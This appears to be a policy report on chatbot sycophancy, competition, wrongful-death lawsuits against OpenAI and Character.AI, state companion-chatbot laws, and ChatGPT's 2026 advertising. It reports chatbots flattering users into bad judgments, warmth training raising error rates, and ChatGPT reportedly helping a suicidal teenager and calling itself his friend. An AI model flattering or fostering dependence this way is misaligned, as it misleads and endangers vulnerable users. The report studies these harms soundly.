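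The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right answer, and in this experiment could earn a bonus for it, whereas someone who has just argued with her sister may want to hear that she was right. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions, and the standard chatbot affected these much as it affected the others. But dividing $3 with a stranger isn't much like defending one's own conduct, and they accept that flattery may have more influence on matters closer to a person's identity.

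Preferences could also change with time. Cheng and colleagues observed a single session, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment took about an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned each person either to have 12 conversations on personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood than people with the neutral one, and this feeling grew during the study, with no sign that they were tiring of it.

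By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), though they spent no less time with them. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it's the kind of harm that competition is least likely to correct, because users who become less satisfied with their friends have no obvious reason to blame the chatbot.

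Most participants chose the flattering chatbot even after trying the others. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore doubt that letting users choose a chatbot's style, as ChatGPT's warmth setting does, will do much to protect them.

### Whether users notice

Users can only punish a company for flattery if they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users tested for flattery by proposing a bad business idea to see whether ChatGPT would object, pretending to be someone else, or asking Claude or Gemini the same question. Some thought the offers of further help at the end of replies were meant to increase engagement.

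About 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about flattery. This figure is a rough estimate based on word lists, and the researchers had searched for posts about flattery, so it doesn't measure how many ChatGPT users are worried. Other users wanted the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against trying to eliminate flattery.

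Even attentive users can misjudge which versions of a chatbot flatter them. One remembered the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed later versions for flattery, although HH, a flattering version, came out that month. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. People who believe their chatbot is impartial have no reason to look for a less flattering one.

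Warning users about flattery may help, but probably not enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a perfectly logical user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her but not how much. As they talk, she revises her beliefs about both the subject and the chatbot. She falls into delusion much less often than a user who suspects nothing, but she still sometimes does. She quickly becomes sceptical of a chatbot that flatters heavily, so moderate flattery may be harder to guard against, and users may also like it best.

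### Warmth and accuracy

When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. A month earlier, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that warmth and sycophancy can be hard to separate. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the original and warmer models questions with checkable answers, including some about medicine and conspiracy theories.

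The warmer models were wrong about 7 percentage points more often on average than the original models, which had error rates between 4% and 35% depending on the task. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. It was about 12 points when the user said they were sad, and sad users are some of the people most likely to want warmth.

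The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check that training in general wasn't to blame. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The warmer models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the problem.

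Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone didn't change how much flattery affected people's judgment. This is consistent with the research on warmth, because their study changed only the tone of a reply, whereas training a model to be warm also changed what it told people. A company could therefore weaken its limit on flattery by accident while trying to make its chatbot more pleasant.

Training can also guard against sycophancy. OpenAI penalised sycophantic answers when it trained GPT-5, which the researchers didn't do with their warmer models. The version of their paper published in Nature in April 2026 has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, with "can reduce" in place of the original's "makes".

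### Flattery across models and over time

If competition steadily increased flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models flattered a little less than later ones, but since 2024 the rise has been too small to distinguish from chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to flatter as much as the experiment's extra-flattering chatbot.

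This is good evidence against a rapid race towards more flattery, at least in advice about economic decisions. But it covers only the first reply, and the researchers reached the models through developer interfaces, which leave out the instructions companies add in their own apps. A short-lived version like HH could also appear without affecting the trend. And competition could itself produce a flat trend if every company had settled on the amount of flattery users like best.

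Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compared four more recent models on praise alone. They scored how much praise a reply contained, *P*, and estimated how much the user had earned, *W*, from the quality of the user's work and the user's expected ability. For example, "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but is too much for an engineer who has solved the same one. Excess praise is *P* − *W*, or zero if the reply contains less praise than the user earned.

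The researchers found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When users offered moral reasoning, the rates were 41.9% for Claude, 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. In chemistry, Claude's rate was only 0.3%. The models flattered most on questions without a checkable answer. These include the kind of personal conflict where people in the other experiments preferred flattery. Training on users' approval could produce this pattern, but the comparison can't show that it did.

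What counts as too much praise is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers, averaging 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Praise is also only one part of user wellbeing, because a chatbot could praise people sparingly and still encourage them to depend on it.

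### What economic models assume and prove

Economists and computer scientists have also studied competition between AI providers mathematically. Their results are more hopeful than the two-company example, but depend on users being able to tell which provider serves them best.

*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) models a market in which companies offer predictions and each user picks at random among the companies whose predictions are right for her. With two companies, a company's market share is ½(*a* + *δ*), where *a* is the share of users it serves accurately and *δ* is the share that only it serves accurately. A company can therefore gain users by being right more often, or by being right where its rival is wrong.

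Suppose there are 100 users, and companies A and B use the same program, which is accurate for 70 of them. Each company gets 35 users, and the other 30 have no accurate service. A then switches to a program that is accurate for only 60 users, but these include the 30 who had no accurate service.

| | Both use the same program | A switches |
|---|---|---|
| Users for whom A is right | 70 | 60 |
| Users for whom B is right | 70 | 70 |
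| A's users | 35 | 45 |
| B's users | 35 | 55 |
| Users with an accurate service | 70 | 100 |

A has become less accurate and gained ten users, so under competition, winning customers no longer depends on improving accuracy. Yet everyone now has an accurate service, and B has gained users too. Einav and Rosenfeld find that competition generally leaves users better off in this model. But the model's users care only about accuracy and can recognise it, so a company would gain nothing from flattery.

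*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that companies have their own aims and may want to steer users. It extends *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which studied a market with a single user. Each company commits to how its chatbot will behave, and each user then chooses the chatbot best for her. The main condition is that a user's interests are roughly a weighted mix of what the companies want from her. For example, one company might gain when she feels better and another when she is well informed, while she cares about both.

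If companies can tailor their chatbots to each user, competition gives a user nearly the best advice possible from the information all the companies share. Her interests are a mix of the companies' aims, so if every company gave her poor advice, at least one would gain if she had better advice. That company could offer it, and she would switch to that company's chatbot.

The argument can fail when a company must offer everyone the same chatbot. Honest advice that the company wants one user to have might lead another to do something the company doesn't want, so it may end up telling everyone very little. Collina and colleagues show that such a market can leave all users with almost no useful information.

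Their hopeful result holds only if users try the chatbots and choose the one that serves them best. In the experiments, people preferred flattery because it made them feel understood, and many mistook it for objectivity. If users choose the chatbot that feels best, a company can win them with flattery, and personalising the chatbot could make the flattery more effective. Ibrahim and colleagues cite early evidence that personalisation increases sycophancy.

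### The missing evidence on retention

No public study has randomly assigned real customers to versions of a chatbot that differ in how much they flatter, then recorded over many months who stays, who pays and who leaves for a rival. The academic experiments mostly record what people say they would do. Chai's 30-day retention test didn't vary flattery. OpenAI's test of HH did measure whether users came back, but the employees who described the result to reporters didn't say how large the effect was.

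The three-week experiment comes closest to testing whether flattery keeps users. About 84% of the people assigned to a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and those assigned to the flattering version were no more likely to finish than the rest. But the researchers paid participants a bonus for finishing, so people had a reason to continue with a chatbot they disliked. With roughly 340 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of several percentage points.

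A much smaller difference would matter to a company. Suppose 60% of users still use a chatbot after six months, and more flattery would raise this to 61%. Researchers would need about 37,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT has roughly 50 million subscribers paying about $20 a month, so one percentage point is 500,000 people and $10 million a month. OpenAI has enough users to run such a test, but it has published no results from one.

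## Lawsuits, regulators and new laws, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Such a suit might make the company weigh the revenue from extra users against the cost of a failed safeguard. Over the next 16 months, more families, state governments and federal regulators took action against chatbot companies, and states began to regulate chatbots directly.

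### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content, but the conversations continued. He died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering HH update.

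Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had brought forward GPT-4o's launch in 2024 to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. If that is true, competition weakened a safety check before launch. The Raines asked the court to require OpenAI to verify users' ages, get parental consent for minors, and automatically end any conversation about methods of suicide.

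In October 2025 the family's lawyers alleged in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep people talking. Their summary for journalists, *News Alert* (2025), described the new claim as a change from alleging reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. TIME reported that the lawyers will have to prove OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them.

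The lawyers also cited OpenAI's published test results as evidence against it. When testers sent GPT-4o a single message asking for self-harm instructions, it passed every time. In tests with several rounds of conversation, it passed 73.5% of the time. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways too, but the gap supports the claim that OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o didn't resemble Adam's use of it. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

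### What OpenAI's rules said

OpenAI's rules changed less than the family's lawyers claim.

| Date | The lawyers' account | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT must refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 8, 2024 | OpenAI drops the refusal rule and makes staying engaged the priority | Don't encourage or enable self-harm; don't change or quit a conversation about mental health |
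| February 12, 2025 | OpenAI stops prohibiting self-harm content | The same ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm; "never" change or quit the conversation |

The 2022 rule concerned requests for harmful content. Read literally, it didn't require ChatGPT to turn away someone who simply said they felt suicidal.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published five days before GPT-4o's launch, said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In its example of a good reply, the model refuses to describe methods of suicide. Separate guidance on mental health instructed the model to stay in the conversation.

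In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations. It kept the ban on encouraging self-harm word for word and gave it the highest level of authority in the document, although the *News Alert* describes the change as reducing the ban to an instruction to take care. The instruction never to quit the conversation had a lower level of authority.

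The family is right that OpenAI put more emphasis on continuing the conversation. It had a good reason, since a person who mentions suicide and hears "I can't answer that" may feel dismissed. OpenAI listed changing the subject as an example of a bad reply. Anthropic later similarly instructed Claude not to end a chat with someone who might be at imminent risk. But continuing is only safe if the model also refuses to help the person harm themselves. By the family's account, ChatGPT repeatedly gave Adam that help, which OpenAI's written rules still prohibited. The model's failure to follow that ban therefore seems a more likely cause of harm than the changes to the rules.

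The timing also complicates the family's claim. OpenAI published the Model Spec in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and wrote that month that it hadn't yet used the spec in its current form for training, although parts came from documents it had used. The published text probably did little to shape GPT-4o, though unpublished instructions might have shaped it earlier.

After the February change, the share of Adam's messages containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April, according to the *News Alert*. But one person's messages aren't enough to show whether the change caused the rise, because his mental health may have been getting worse for other reasons and OpenAI released another flattering version of GPT-4o on March 27.

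Neither version of the Model Spec gives engagement or competition as a reason for the self-harm guidance. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". Internal messages could support his claim, but the published rules alone don't. The allegation that OpenAI cut testing short to launch before Google concerns competition more directly, and emails about the launch date could confirm or refute it.

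### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. TechSpot reported that the company blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited its terms, which prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also told the court that Adam's depression and suicidal thoughts had begun before he used ChatGPT, and that he was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

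In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and wrote that the original complaint had quoted selectively from Adam's chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. The statement doesn't discuss the changes to the Model Spec.

Adam's medical history is relevant to what caused his death. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the safeguards were defective, because safeguards against self-harm exist mainly for people already at risk. The argument about terms of service has the same problem, since a suicidal teenager is unlikely to stop because he has broken a contract.

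### The cases that followed

Megan Garcia had filed a similar suit in October 2024 against Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the two companies had agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether they were responsible.

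Other suits against OpenAI came from people of different ages with different problems. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man who says ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

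A California court has combined many of the OpenAI cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect four suits from October 2026 to join it. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported on December 1 that the families were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

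State governments sued too. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the staff of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, lists a Kentucky suit accusing Character.AI of using addictive design to hook minors. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character called Emilie that claimed to be a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued it on October 14.

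Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. Flattery therefore carries a legal risk that it didn't carry when OpenAI released HH.

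Because the claim is about deception, a company that advertises a protection has a stronger reason to keep it. Dropping it quietly could make the advertisement false. But a cautious company might respond by promising less.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their companions for safety, limited harm to children and informed parents of the risks. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. Such inquiries can lead to lawsuits, but neither had produced a published rule on flattery or emotional reliance.

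### New protections for teenagers

In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and adjust its settings. If the company detects signs of acute distress in the teenager, it contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert unless they have opted out, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post got around the controls in minutes by signing out and creating a new account. The controls also don't protect teenagers whose parents never set them up.

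In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, and it limited their chat time in the meantime. The company was facing lawsuits and questions from regulators when it gave up its main product for this age group, although competition alone would have encouraged it to keep those users chatting.

Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represents families suing chatbot companies, told the Associated Press that Character.AI hadn't explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy. She also worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on their companions. A similar change in 2023 had been painful for adult users of Replika.

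OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025 and said the American Psychological Association had reviewed an early draft. The principles include taking extra care when a teenager asks the model to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign of his intentions where his family might find it.

The company also began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, so its protections no longer depended on teenagers giving their real birthdays. The system had mistaken some minors for adults while the company was planning an adult mode.

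On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The company automatically places users in this version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Teenagers therefore don't have to opt in, and they can't dismiss the protection with a passcode as they could with TikTok's time limit.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec's rules on relationships with teenagers the same day. Under these rules, the chatbot shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that OpenAI also tells the model not to call itself a friend. The rules address the kind of bond that the Raines say ChatGPT formed with Adam when it described itself as "still your friend".

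OpenAI has published little evidence of how well any of this works. The JCOTS report is sceptical of such measures in general. It concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have mostly failed to address harm, and it notes that chatbots lack independent safety testing. A useful test of ChatGPT for Teens would be to exchange several hundred messages with it from a teenager's account and count how often the model broke each rule.

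Adults got fewer new protections. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let them name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if they seemed to need support. The feature relies on people choosing a contact before they are in trouble, and a user who sees a chatbot as their only friend may have nobody to name.

### What the state laws require

New York and California passed the first US laws on companion chatbots in 2025. These were their main provisions as passed:

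| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their feelings and keep up personal conversations | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Reminders | Every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human | For known minors, every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
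| Crisis procedure | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer the user to help |
| Sexual content | No rule | No sexually explicit material for known minors |
| Main exemptions | Customer service and productivity tools | Customer service, some video game characters and smart speakers |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

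A reminder every three hours is a weak limit. Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, so he would have seen at most one reminder a day, and none if he split the time into shorter sessions. The crisis procedures are more relevant to his case, but the phrase "reasonable efforts" leaves companies and courts to decide how much is enough.

The penalties are small for large companies. In the earlier example, a company gained $50 million a year by dropping a wellbeing feature. New York's maximum fine for a violation lasting a full year is about $5.5 million, so the company would keep most of the gain. In California, 50,000 people would each have to win $1,000 to cancel it. Individual claims for serious harm could cost far more. Nine awards as large as the $6 million verdict in the Los Angeles social media case would exceed $50 million.

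By the end of July 2026, state legislatures had considered about 100 chatbot bills and governors had signed 16, according to JCOTS. Several states used SB 243 as a model. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety laws. JCOTS reports that this led several states to focus on minors.

Exemptions may matter as much as penalties. Some advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions at the industry's request. JCOTS notes concerns that the long list of exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots. ChatGPT, for example, is a productivity tool for most of its users and a companion for others. JCOTS argues that separating productivity tools from companions makes little sense for policy, because any chatbot capable of emotional conversation can cause the same harms.

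Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would give companies a single standard on the matters it covers by blocking states from making their own rules, including stricter ones.

### How far common rules help

In the two-company example, a rule that binds both companies can solve the problem if regulators can check compliance and the penalty is large enough. A break reminder is easy to check, since an inspector can open the app and wait for it to appear. SB 243's reminder rule requires little of OpenAI, which was already interrupting long chats before the law passed, but it stops the company from removing the reminders for teenagers in California if growth slows.

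California's rules for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is under 18, so a company that estimates ages takes on duties that a rival can avoid by not checking. Common Sense Media found that Grok's app accepted any age its testers entered. A teenager who dislikes ChatGPT for Teens can therefore use Grok instead, and OpenAI may still lose users because of its protections.

The Raines' lawyers used OpenAI's own message flags and test scores as evidence against it. They would have had less to quote from a company that measured less. If only careful companies keep such records, the threat of a lawsuit could discourage research into harm. JCOTS suggests requiring companies to report harmful incidents and file risk assessments, which would reduce the advantage of not measuring harm.

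These two laws largely don't cover flattery of adults. A chatbot could remind a user every three hours that it isn't human and refer her to a helpline when she mentions suicide, but still agree with everything she says about her marriage. Adults can be harmed too, and a 2026 Pew survey cited by JCOTS found that 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

JCOTS proposes several options for all users that Virginia's legislators could adopt. They could require companies to offer a default model with limited sycophancy and no imitation of human empathy, while letting adults choose something more intimate. They could also require a break reminder every two hours and an easy way to leave a chat.

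A limit on sycophancy would be the hardest of these to enforce, because companies and regulators would probably disagree about how much praise is too much, as teachers and researchers did. Requiring companies to publish sycophancy scores before and after each update would be more practical. Users and rivals could then see when flattery increased, although it would still be allowed.

### Privacy, free expression and age checks

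Rules for minors also affect adults because companies have to work out which users are minors. If age prediction misclassified 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million adult weekly users as minors, 8 million adults would get the teen version. They can verify their age to leave it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, but someone who talks to ChatGPT about an illness or an affair may not want to prove their identity. Classifying fewer users as minors would spare some of these adults but give more teenagers the adult version.

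Age checks can also mean collecting more information about children. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and of failing to take appropriate steps to find out which users are children. A company can satisfy both demands only if it checks ages using little data and deletes that data quickly. JCOTS recommends not specifying a method and restricting intimate features to people with accounts, though a teenager could still lie about their age when opening one.

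Alerts to parents and trusted contacts can bring help to someone who would never ask for it, but a teenager who is afraid of her parents may stop confiding in ChatGPT if it might contact them. OpenAI limits the intrusion by not letting parents read their children's private chats, though this means parents may see nothing until the system detects an emergency.

Companies may argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. The judge in Garcia's case rejected this defence, but the settlement means no appeals court will review her decision. Users may have rights too, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. That argument is stronger against a ban on topics than against a break reminder, which leaves people free to continue. A legal limit on flattery would fall between the two, because it would regulate how a chatbot responds to an adult's opinions.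 In August 2026, JCOTS thought it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on these grounds.

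## Advertising, unlimited chat and assistants that write first, 2026

While courts and legislators were raising the cost of harming users, OpenAI began earning money from people who use ChatGPT for free by showing them ads, starting in February 2026. It removed their limit on text messages in August, and in October its new always-on assistants began texting some subscribers unprompted. Anthropic refused to put ads in Claude. Both companies were also selling more tools for work, which could make them less dependent on casual conversation.

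### How ads change the value of a message

A subscriber's extra messages only add to the company's costs, and so does every message from a free user who sees no ads. Ads can make the free user's messages profitable, as they do on social media.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply costs 0.2 cents to produce, one reply in ten carries an ad, and each ad brings in 5 cents on average. The company's monthly result from one person would be:

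| | 10 messages a day | 100 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber paying $20, no ads | $19.40 profit | $14.00 profit |
| Free user, no ads | $0.60 loss | $6.00 loss |
| Free user, with ads | $0.90 profit | $9.00 profit |

Heavy use lowers the profit from the subscriber by $5.40 but makes the free user who sees ads ten times as profitable. The subscriber is still more profitable in both columns, so the company would gain most by persuading free users to pay.

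That is probably true of ChatGPT as well. OpenAI's finance chief said in early December that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is $2.50 a year for each of 1.2 billion weekly users, while a subscription at $20 a month brings in $240 a year. The average for people who see ads must be higher than $2.50, because most subscribers and all known minors see none.

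OpenAI reported that by August, most ad campaigns in ChatGPT were billed per click or used bids aimed at outcomes such as sales. A long conversation without clicks therefore brings in little ad revenue.

OpenAI also keeps ads away from emotional conversations. Suppose 90 of the heavy user's 100 daily messages are about her loneliness and carry no ads. The company earns $1.50 a month from the other ten, spends $6 on replies and loses $4.50. If OpenAI applies this rule consistently, it earns nothing directly from prolonging the conversations most likely to create emotional reliance. It may still gain indirectly, since someone who confides in ChatGPT every evening will probably also ask it questions that can carry ads, such as which shoes to buy or where to go on holiday.

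### OpenAI's promises about ads

About three weeks before the launch, OpenAI published its rules for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers would not see conversations. Only logged-in adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan would get ads, and OpenAI would always offer a paid plan without them. During the test, it would show no ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or to anyone it believed was under 18.

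OpenAI also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), this promise would be harder to keep than the ones about privacy and ad placement.

OpenAI could keep this promise and still encourage people to open ChatGPT six times a day instead of three, because it has never promised to ignore return visits. Ads earn money when people see or click on them, so revenue depends on how many conversations people start as well as how long each one lasts. Only months before the ads began, OpenAI staff were working towards a target for daily active users.

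OpenAI didn't repeat the promise when the ads went live on February 9. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) has a section called "Long-term value", the heading under which the promise had appeared in January, but this version describes how ads help people discover products. OpenAI also left the promise out in August, when it announced that ads had reached $1 billion a year. Both announcements refer to the January principles, so OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, and it has made a similar commitment in connection with the Model Spec. But OpenAI will find the promise easier to abandon if customers no longer hear it.

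### What is known about the results

In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong. It gave no figures for any of these results. A low dismissal rate could mean people find the ads useful or have learned to ignore them.

None of the results shows whether people chat more than they did before the ads. OpenAI could find out fairly easily, because it introduced ads in different countries at different times. It could compare messages per free user in Britain, where ads began in August, with the same figure in countries that had had ads since the spring. If use rose faster wherever ads had just begun, that would be a reason to look for product changes that encouraged it.

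ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Friar said annualized revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season. The $3 billion figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, so that rate may not last.

Competition is only one of the pressures to keep this growth going. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) linked the August milestone to OpenAI's need to justify its valuation before going public. Competition from Google had in fact delayed the ads in December 2025.

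The ads have also become more prominent. In January OpenAI planned to put them below ChatGPT's answers. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that people can talk to after clicking on an ad. The business paying for the ad has an interest in keeping the customer talking until she buys something. In October OpenAI announced picture ads that would appear while ChatGPT was generating an image.

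The rule on sensitive topics appears to have survived this expansion. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI still checks whether each conversation is suitable for ads and tries to keep them out of emotionally vulnerable ones. Commercial pressure supports this protection, since few advertisers would want their brand to appear beside a conversation about suicide. OpenAI lets some advertisers list phrases to avoid, and is developing tests with DoubleVerify and IAS to evaluate where ads appear.

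The difficult cases are conversations that don't look sensitive. The same October announcement promoted good results for WeightWatchers and Dose, a wellness brand. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule on health, because a WeightWatchers ad could appear beside a request for recipes. But someone asking for low-calorie recipes might have an eating disorder that her message doesn't reveal.

### Anthropic's refusal

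Anthropic announced in February that Claude would remain free of ads. *Claude is a space to think* gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes like stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell something. The user couldn't easily tell which motive was behind a recommendation.

OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers addresses that example. But Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximise how long people used Claude and how often they came back, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also warned that companies tend to expand advertising once their revenue targets depend on it. ChatGPT's new ad formats fit that warning, although OpenAI still keeps ads out of sensitive conversations.

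*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) similarly argues that advertising gives companies a stronger financial reason to keep people engaged, which could lead chatbots to manipulate users emotionally. It also cites the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues as showing that flattery made people more likely to return. That probably refers to what participants said they would do, because those with the flattering chatbot were no more likely to finish their conversations. The argument about incentives is plausible, but no public data yet show that ads have made any chatbot more flattering or harder to leave.

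Refusing ads was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions and has far fewer free users. The refusal may also attract customers who distrust ads, in which case it would help Anthropic compete. Anthropic acknowledged that other companies might reasonably choose differently, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

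Ads also benefit people who can't afford a subscription, who may prefer a capable chatbot with ads to a weaker or more limited one without. And a company without ads can still encourage dependence to keep its subscribers. Claude's published instructions had a rule against encouraging people to keep talking, and Anthropic removed it later that year, when the company had no ad revenue to gain.

### Changes to ChatGPT from March to October

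ChatGPT's release notes show a mixture of changes rather than a steady move toward making it harder to leave. A steady move might be expected if ads had pushed OpenAI in that direction.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Pressure to keep chatting | Wellbeing limit announced with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer caveats and dead ends | Raises slightly | None |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers | Lowers | The change is itself a protection |
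| August 6 | Unlimited text chats for free and Go users | Raises | None for adults |
| August 7 | ChatGPT ends background voice sessions that seem inactive | Hardly any effect | None |
| August 14 | Some paying users get personalised suggestions | Raises slightly | None |
| August 25 | Free users can schedule three tasks | Raises slightly | Each task runs at most once a day |
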